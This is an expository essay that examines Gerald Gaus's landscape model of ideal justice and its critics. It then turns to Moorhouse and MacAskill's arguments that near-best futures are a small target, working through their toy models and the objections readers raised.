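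Gaus concludes that as N and K grow, The Choice becomes "essentially certain" to arise. This holds for contributions drawn at random, but interdependent parts can also help one another. Suppose that a part in the ring contributes 20 when it is off, 30 when it is on and the next part is off, and 40 when both are on. K is still 1, but the totals with zero, one, two and three parts on are 60, 70, 90 and 120, so there is only one peak. We therefore have to know whether institutions hinder one another, not just whether they affect one another.

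Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that real institutions are interdependent. They found that institutions consist of many rules that depend strongly on one another and on local conditions, so changing one rule can produce a very different result. This supports a value of K well above 0, though it doesn't establish how many peaks there are.

### Judging a society from far away

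In Kauffman's model, every arrangement has a definite score, which a computer can calculate as easily for a distant arrangement as for a near one. Gaus adds the "Neighbourhood Constraint", the claim that people can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, but not very different ones.

Eight of the 81 societies differ from the present one in a single domain, 24 in two, 32 in three and 16 in all four. The democratic socialist's ideal is one of the 32 that differ in three. Gaus asks how anyone could know what life would be like in MBDM, where the market supplies public goods, a bureaucracy hands out private goods, voters set incomes and the market allocates jobs. Social scientists have mostly studied societies in which markets supply private goods and largely determine incomes, so they have little evidence about how these four arrangements would interact.

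The constraint undermines the calculation with p. Gaus thinks useful probabilities exist only for nearby societies, so the democratic socialist has no reliable way to decide whether p is above or below one third. She can't be sure of the 100 either. In the example she doesn't know the score of DMBM, yet she claims to know the score of DMDD, which is even further away.

If her society reached DMBM, she would learn more about how votes and bureaucracies work together, and Gaus thinks she would almost certainly revise her opinion of DMDD drastically. She might lower its score to 55 and decide that the best society is one she hasn't considered yet, or one she has already left behind. She would be revising her prediction of how DMDD would work, and not necessarily her standards of justice, as a new parent might revise their values. DMDD is a set of institutions, not a full description of their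 results, so to someone who can't predict those results it is more like a lottery than an outcome.

Gaus compares the problem to a manufacturer's search for a better product. Most of its research teams make small changes to the current version, because they can tell fairly quickly whether these are improvements. But small changes can lead to a dead end, as happened when Sony's engineers perfected the Betamax video recorder. So the firm may also pay a few teams to work on something radical, such as laser discs, though it can't say how likely they are to succeed and has no design for many of the possible products.

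However, distance is only a rough guide to what people can judge. Americans can study how institutions work in Denmark, even though the two countries differ in many ways. This evidence is imperfect, since a Danish institution might work differently alongside American ones, but it is much better than the evidence about a society that has never existed. The constraint is most convincing for ideals that nobody has tried, which include many of the famous ones.

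### Searching with two maps

When one person can't see how to improve a society, other people may. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this as a group of people trying to solve the same problem. The people in the model agree on how good each solution is, but they organise the possible solutions differently, so each considers different options to be close to the current one.

Gaus gives a second map of the five societies. Here BMBM lies between the present society and the ideal:

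DMMM – BMMM – BMBM – DMBM – DMDD

Suppose DMBM scores 70. On the democratic socialist's own map, the scores in order are 60, 50, 40, 70 and 100. If she moves from the present society to BMBM, she is at one end of the map and can't reach a better society without going back through worse ones. On the second map, the scores are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 100, so DMBM is the next step from BMBM, and DMDD is the step after that. Neither step involves a loss, so The Choice no longer arises.

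A group that shares its ideas gets stuck only at a society that is a local peak on every member's map. Adding people with new maps can remove such traps and never creates one, but it doesn't guarantee that the group escapes. If DMBM scored 45, BMBM would be a local peak on both maps, and the group would need a third map to escape.

Diversity can also improve predictions, and Gaus uses a theorem of Page's to explain how. If several people predict a number and we average their predictions, then

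(error of the average)² = average squared error − variance of the predictions

Suppose three people predict scores of 50, 75 and 100 for DMBM, and the true score is 70. Their squared errors are 400, 25 and 900, which average 441.7. The variance of their predictions is 416.7. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the average prediction, which is wrong by only 5 points because the individual errors largely cancel out. If they had predicted 90, 95 and 100, the average would have been wrong by 25 points, because everyone was too optimistic. This is a danger with societies that nobody has lived in, since people may all rely on the same hopes or the same limited history.

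Gaus accepts that different perspectives help, but he sees two obstacles. First, a step that looks short on one person's map may look long on another's, so others can't easily check whether it is an improvement. Second, Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone scores societies in the same way, but people who disagree deeply about justice don't. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may barely understand each other's proposals.

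In Gaus's example, an evangelical and an atheist can learn from each other indirectly: the evangelical talks to a Roman Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Gaus therefore favours an "Open Society", in which people with many views of justice live under shared rules and such chains can form. People who want to know what perfect justice is have a reason to support such a society, although they will probably never all agree on one ideal.

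### Whether the landscape hides the argument

Wiens thinks the picture of a landscape focuses attention on how we reach the highest peak rather than on how we know it is the highest. Gaus's model takes each society's score as given. Wiens compares this to the Human Development Index, which combines figures on life expectancy, education and income. Statisticians work out Angola's score from Angolan data alone and only then compare it with Norway's. The numbers in a utility function instead summarise comparisons that a person has already made.

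Wiens proposes a model that contains a set of societies, a ranking of them based on pairwise comparisons, and some constraints, such as assumptions about what motivates people, but no map. The ideal is whichever society ranks highest among those that satisfy the constraints. To justify an ideal, a philosopher has to defend the comparisons that put it at the top. Wiens thinks that Rawls argues this way, and that Gaus himself does too. Gaus assumes that people disagree deeply about justice, compares several ways they could live together, and concludes that the best are those that permit whatever isn't prohibited, protect individual rights and use markets. On Wiens's account, Gaus's Open Society is therefore an ideal too.

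Gaus replies that the landscape is no longer a metaphor, because "peak" and "distance" have exact definitions in the NK model. Game theorists likewise still talk about "players" and "moves", though their theory doesn't depend on any resemblance to board games. He also argues that Wiens's test makes an ideal too easy to find, because almost any list of options has a best one, so almost every choice would involve an ideal. Yet the test also makes an ideal too hard to find, because one has to show that it is better than every other possible society, which with ten domains means 59,048 comparisons. Gaus thinks that the great utopian writers, such as Plato and Thomas More, instead imagined a society in which people treated one another with full justice, and judged it on its own merits.

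Gaus says that the Open Society's institutions are "maximal", meaning that no others are better, but that no set of institutions is the best. Law and music were both maximal in this sense for the undecided graduate.

Gaus has another reason for wanting scores. Rawls asked whether a reasonably just society is possible at all. Knowing which society ranks first wouldn't have answered his question, since that society may still be terrible. A utility function can't show whether the top outcome is good enough either, because its zero and unit are arbitrary. Scores on a scale where 100 means "fully just" can show this, but only if justice can be measured on such a scale. Wiens regards this as a strong assumption, and Gaus doesn't defend it. Wiens's request for an argument therefore remains unanswered, though he describes his remarks as cautionary and not as a criticism of the model.

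### Whether justice has to give directions

A more basic objection is that a theory of justice doesn't have to be a guide. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund argues that a standard of justice can be correct, and worth understanding, even if no society will ever meet it. He has in mind standards that people could meet but almost certainly won't, because they lack the motivation. He also denies that we would necessarily benefit from trying to get as close to true justice as we can.

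In his book, Gaus takes the opposite view. Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, quotes his remark that "to think about justice is to think about where we should move". Dufek and Mencl find an implicit answer to Estlund in Gaus's book: if most of the societies that a theory ranks are out of reach, the theory can't direct anyone's pursuit of justice. That is true, but it answers Estlund only if the purpose of such a theory is to direct the pursuit of justice, which he denies. Gaus's model concerns whether we can find and reach the top of a ranking. It has no bearing on whether the ranking is correct. Gaus and Estlund agree that comparisons aren't enough. Estlund points out that someone who could only say that one society is more just than another couldn't say that a slave-owning society is unjust.

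In *Ideal Theory*, Stone (2020) accepts for the sake of argument that an ideal should guide action, but objects that no contemporary theory of justice fits Gaus's model. Stone thinks that even libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who care a great deal about their ideal of a minimal state, judge societies only by how close they come to that state and have no separate score for justice. He adds that Gaus never shows why using both measures would be desirable.

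Gaus had already said in 2018 that he was describing "an interesting class of ideal theories" and not all of them. His main examples are Plato's *Republic*, More's *Utopia* and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which don't help against an objection about contemporary theories. He has a better answer on the second point. In the example with 81 societies, the democratic socialist values resemblance to DMDD because her society has to build DMDD out of the institutions it already has, not for its own sake. However, this suggests that she should measure how hard each change would be, and a small change in institutions can be harder to make than a large one. Gaus considers this and rejects it because he thinks feasibility doesn't produce a consistent set of distances. For instance, it may be easier to abolish an institution than to restore it, so the distance between two societies would depend on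 which one you start from.

### Whether reformers really face The Choice

In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, Neufeld and Watson doubt that The Choice is a serious problem for followers of Rawls. They complain that Gaus gives very few real cases, most of them twentieth-century communist movements. Rawls favoured a "property-owning democracy", which spreads wealth and education widely from the start instead of only redistributing income afterwards. Neufeld and Watson list reforms that might bring the United States closer to it, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. They think each reform would be both an improvement now and a step towards the ideal.

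They also describe how someone could arrive at an ideal by starting with local problems. A citizen who supports several reforms has to check that they wouldn't undermine one another. As she adds proposals and makes them fit together, she gradually develops a picture of a just society. She can change it as she learns more, so she never has to give up nearby improvements for a distant goal.

Gaus replies that institutions that can coexist may still interact badly. For example, a vote on public goods can coexist with a market in incomes, but the rich may control the vote. This is a fair warning about any long list of reforms, but it doesn't show that the reforms on Neufeld and Watson's list conflict. Public funding of campaigns is meant to prevent the problem in Gaus's example. Gaus also made up the scores of 40 and 60, and he describes the fall to 40 only as "a distinct possibility". The NK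 model gives a reason to expect conflicts somewhere, but only detailed study of particular reforms could show where.

Neufeld and Watson also think an ideal can be useful even when there is a single peak. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls might agree on the first few reforms and then diverge, and a sketch of each ideal could help someone decide which path to take. This is a good reason to describe ideals, but it applies to choosing between two rankings, while Gaus asks how to find the top of one.

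Räikkä accepts that people sometimes have to choose between local gains and an ideal, but thinks they can often pursue both. In one of his examples, a head teacher wants to eliminate bullying but knows she won't manage it soon. She appoints one committee to work out how to end it and another to decide how to handle the cases that will occur in the meantime. The money runs out before either committee finishes, so the two aims conflict only because her budget is too small. Dufek and Mencl object that Räikkä assumes everyone agrees on how to judge the results, whereas Gaus thinks people in a free society will disagree about this.

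Even people who agree can't always pursue two options at once. The manufacturer can keep selling video recorders while a few engineers experiment with laser discs, and a school can have two committees, but a country can't have a bureaucracy control incomes and leave them to the market at the same time. It can try a new arrangement in one town or industry, which would extend the range of societies that people can judge. However, a local trial may miss the effects that appear only when the whole country changes, and those are the effects that make distant societies hard to predict.

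## How small a target the best futures are

Gaus's reformers have trouble finding the top-ranked society. How much they lose by missing it depends on how much worse the others are. If most of the societies within reach are nearly as good as the best one, it hardly matters which of them people end up in.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought ask what share of the futures humanity could reach would come close to the best under a given ranking. They conclude that the share is very small on most plausible rankings. (The figure of one in 7,400 for the sphere was a share of rankings, not of futures.)

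### From extinction to the best feasible future

The scale is like the first traveller's, with extinction at 0 instead of home and the "best feasible future" at 1 instead of Paris.

The best feasible future, as distinct from the best imaginable one, lies at the 99.99th percentile, so a well-informed observer would give humanity only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, and "near-best", or a "eutopia", if above 0.9.

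On a "fussy" view, mostly-great futures have a very low probability, say less than 1%. The higher their probability on a view, the more "easygoing" that view is. These probabilities assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it may be.

It isn't obvious that a sensible view would be fussy. Consider a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. If this future has a value below 0.5, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to believe. They add that someone could accept it and still think taking the gamble is wrong because it risks other people's lives.

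### Multiplying five factors or averaging them

One reason to be fussy is that a single flaw might ruin an otherwise excellent future. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, and even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. The common-sense utopia could have hidden flaws too, such as treating conscious computer programs as property or banning the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. It might also be far too small, if adding happy people makes the world better.

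Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and is independent of the others. Since each factor averages 1/2, the expected value of the future is

(1/2)^N = 2^(−N)

If a future's value is the product of its factors, five factors of 1/2 each give a value of 1/32, or about 0.03. A future can also do well on nearly every factor and still score very little. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

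We can calculate what share of the futures in this model are mostly great. With five factors, the probability that the product V is greater than x is

P(V > x) = 1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x

This probability is 0.1% when x is 0.4774, so that is the value of the 99.9th-percentile future. Half of it is 0.2387, for which L is 1.4325 and the probability is

1 − 0.2387 × 4.124 = 0.0156

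So about 1.6% of futures, or one in 64, have at least half the value of the 99.9th-percentile future.

Now suppose that value is the average of the same five factors. The 99.9th-percentile future then has a value of 0.869, and half of that is 0.4346. A future beats this if its factors add up to more than s = 5 × 0.4346 = 2.173, which has a probability of

1 − (s⁵ − 5(s − 1)⁵ + 10(s − 2)⁵)/120 = 0.689

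The share is 69% instead of 1.6%. Both calculations use the same futures and probabilities, so the whole difference comes from the formula for value. The two formulas agree when there is only one factor, and they differ more with each added factor.

| Number of factors | Expected value of the product | Share reaching half the benchmark, if value is the product | Share reaching half the benchmark, if value is the average |
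|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 17% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 6.0% | 57% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.6% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.45% | 89% |

The benchmark here is the 99.9th percentile because Moorhouse and MacAskill use it in their example, although they define the best feasible future by the 99.99th. With the 99.99th percentile, the shares for five factors are 0.62% and 62%. The gap between the formulas is still very large, but multiplying five factors now counts as fussy by the rough 1% standard, which it didn't at the 99.9th percentile.

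We therefore can't use the model to show that good futures are rare unless we already have a reason to multiply. As an analogy, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to the typical person's than to that of people with the best lives. Multiplying is plausible for pain, which can spoil everything else, but less plausible for variety. If everyone in a happy, free society is much alike, perhaps the society loses only whatever variety would have added. The toy model multiplies for every flaw, but some flaws may only subtract from a future's value.

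### Independence, drift and completeness

The figure of 1.6% also depends on the factors being independent. If all five were always equal, the product would reach half its 99.9th-percentile value in 13% of futures, and the average would do so in 50%. Real factors are probably partly correlated, because a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may well do the same with others. But correlation makes much less difference than the choice between multiplying and averaging the factors.

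The model also assumes that nobody steers toward better futures. Suppose that people reliably get every factor to between 0.8 and 1. The product is then at least 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so every future exceeds the old threshold of 0.2387. Combinations in this range make up only 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, of the original possibilities. People now always reach a future above the threshold, even though such futures are still as small a share of those possibilities as before.

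The benchmark has to stay fixed for this comparison to make sense. Otherwise, as MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, anything that improved every possible future would also raise the standard, and the target would move away as people approached it.

Completeness matters too. A future with four factors at 0.9 and one at 0.2 has 87% of the value of the 99.9th-percentile future if value is the average of the factors, but only 27% if value is the product. Someone who is undecided between the two formulas, as the graduate was between law and music, can't say whether this future is mostly great. In a footnote, MacAskill calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leaves the case without it to later work.

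### Views with no upper limit on value

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument, which doesn't use the toy model. They sort views by how much value people could create with a given amount of resources (matter, energy, space and time). On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good a world could be. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example of a view that is both unbounded and linear.

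On such a view, a mostly great future needs enormous scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A mostly great future also has to use its resources well, because its score is the share of resources it uses multiplied by the share of their potential value it achieves. A civilisation that used 70% of the accessible resources and achieved 70% of their potential value would score 0.49 and just miss the threshold.

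The second requirement is harder to meet if few uses of resources are nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very few to be, because value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, like wealth or the size of cities, with a few cases far above the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. They doubt he would have made the trade.

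This evidence is thin. It concerns the intensity of human experiences, which may not measure their value and doesn't show how much energy it takes to produce them. But a weaker claim is enough for the argument. A future civilisation could use a galaxy in an astronomical number of ways, and it would be surprising if a large share of them were at least half as good as the best.

MacAskill considers one reason even a utilitarian might value extra resources less and less. If it is possible to create infinite value, she might care mainly about the probability of doing so. She would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to her chances. He replies that her view would remain fussy, because the future would still have to be organised around a very specific and unusual goal.

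### Views with an upper limit

On a linear view, the common-sense utopia is much less valuable than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, because that utopia fits within our solar system. Many people find this absurd, and an upper limit on value avoids it. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, whether such a limit also makes a view easygoing, by letting a modest civilisation get most of the way to it, depends on what the limit applies to.

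Suppose a bounded view applies to the universe as a whole, and a universe with G units of good has a value of G/(G + 1). If humanity is alone, one unit of good is worth 0.5 and half a unit is worth 0.33, so doing half as much achieves two thirds of the value. But if other civilisations have already created 1,000 units, half a unit from humanity adds only 50.02% of the value that a whole unit would, because the curve is almost straight over such a short distance. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If it does, the bounded view is linear in practice, and just as fussy as a linear view.

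The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere, but this leads to odd choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. With plan A, humanity adds 5 units either way, so the total is 5 or 15. With plan B, humanity adds 15.1 units if the rest of the universe has 0, and destroys 4.9 if it has 10, so the total is 15.1 or 5.1. Plan B stochastically dominates plan A, because it offers the same chances of totals that are 0.1 units higher. But someone who puts a low limit on the value of humanity's contribution will prefer plan A, because she thinks adding 15.1 units is only slightly better than adding 5, which doesn't make up for the risk of destroying 4.9.

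Even if we accept this, the view may still be fussy, depending on how it combines good and bad things. One method applies the limit to the goods and the bads separately and then adds the results. Suppose that the common-sense utopia, with its single star, gets halfway to the upper limit, and that bads count in the same way as goods. Now imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something bad. That is one star's worth of bads, which is halfway to the lower limit. The goods are worth at most 1 and the bads −0.5, so the total is at most 0.5, and the future isn't mostly great. For scale, the world's wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent.

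This happens because, on this view, the total amount of bad matters rather than its proportion. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no limit, even less bad is enough to spoil the future.

The other method is to subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the limit. One bad part in 10²² now makes no noticeable difference, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing. They object that, on this view, a small change to a future can change its value too abruptly. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out some larger number of galaxies of happiness, so that the whole is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole mostly great.

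The view may also favour extinction. If the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, even a 0.02% chance of it outweighs a 99.98% chance of the best future. A lower limit on value would prevent this, but in a world already close to that limit, any amount of extra suffering would hardly count.

These are serious problems, but the linear view has one at least as bad, since it values a tiny chance of a perfect future above a guaranteed utopia. The argument gives good reason to think that easygoing views are a small minority of the possible views, but weaker reason to think that they are false, because the number of such views doesn't determine how plausible they are.

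### Being unsure which view is right

Someone might divide her confidence equally among an unbounded view, a view with an upper and a lower limit, and a view with only an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that the common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is 0.53, so the utopia would count as mostly great after all.

But the average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Nothing in the views fixes a common scale, just as nothing fixed one for the parents' utilities for law and music. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. This made the best feasible future far better on the unbounded view, so anything of a known size shrank in comparison. Strangely, someone who averaged in this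 way would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former influence over ordinary choices.

Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer to give all views the same spread of values, as MacAskill had proposed with Cotton-Barratt and Ord, or to look for outcomes on which two views seem to agree. Both methods give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures, which makes the combined view fussier. But the methods differ on whether to take a safe option or gamble on a eutopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a firm conclusion.

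### A small target that people aim at

Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, to warn against concluding that a great future is unlikely just because the target is small, since its likelihood depends on whether people will aim at it.

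They doubt that most people will. People with different moral views agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, people could pursue their final goals directly. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values getting what one wants would then build very different worlds. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

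Advice from superintelligent AI could correct factual and logical errors. But people might start with different values, or not care what they would think after long reflection. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people would reach the same views after reflection. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best to aim for the same future.

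Greater wealth might help, since people who have everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good. There is little sign of this so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year.

They think compromise is more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. But if two groups both hold linear views and disagree about how to use every galaxy, dividing the galaxies equally gives each group only about half of what it wants.

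Bargaining also lets one group threaten to create something another group hates unless it gets its way. On the view that goods and bads count separately, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that these arguments first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and that he then settled on 5–10%. These figures are expected values, not probabilities of reaching a great future. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and otherwise nothing of value, or the certainty of a future 7% as good as the best feasible one.

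MacAskill uses similar figures to compare two aims. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future worth 0.1 if it does, then removing all risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. He doesn't conclude that the second aim should have 36 times the priority, because it is probably much harder to make progress on.

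### Objections from readers

The researcher Carl Shulman accepted for the sake of argument that value is a product of many factors. But if the future is that fragile, he argued, it will fail whatever we fix, because people will still get many other factors wrong. He concluded that we can do more good in worlds where things tend to go right, by preventing a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship.

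The toy model supports him when there are many factors. Guaranteeing that one factor out of 100 is perfect doubles the expected value from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹, which is still practically nothing. MacAskill replied that the objection might not hold for five factors, where the same change raises the expected value from 0.03 to 0.06. He added that someone might be able to improve all the factors together, or might live in a world where all but one are already right. In the second case, perfecting the last factor raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1.

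He agreed with Shulman about worlds where people converge on the right values. But he didn't think we should focus on easygoing views just because success is more likely if they are true. That would again assume that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view.

Another reader, Rafael, questioned the idea of a target in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026). The essays compare humanity to a ship looking for an island. Rafael, citing Gaus, pictured a ship that drifts through better and worse waters and may never arrive anywhere. He asked why humanity shouldn't concentrate on reaching better waters nearby, since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the ship to miss the island.

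Moorhouse conceded much of this. He said that how well things go on the voyage matters too, and that the comparison wrongly suggests a future either succeeds or fails. He didn't think people should always do whatever makes a great future most likely, since that could mean giving someone enormous power and hoping for the best. He proposed only a rule of thumb, which is to ask whether an action makes great futures more likely, and he hoped it would usually recommend the same things as gradual improvement. Preventing a few people from seizing power, for example, seems good for both purposes. But whether the two agree depends on which choices people will face, and Gaus's example of voting on public goods shows how they could recommend different things.

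Moorhouse also warned in the thread that the scale can make a good future sound empty, because it only compares that future with the best feasible one. A future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever had.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the first essay, doubted that any of this should change what people do now. The commenter argued that if well-meaning people control advanced AI that does what they intend, they can take their time to work out which future is best. MacAskill answered that the questions matter, but that the work is exploratory and it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them.
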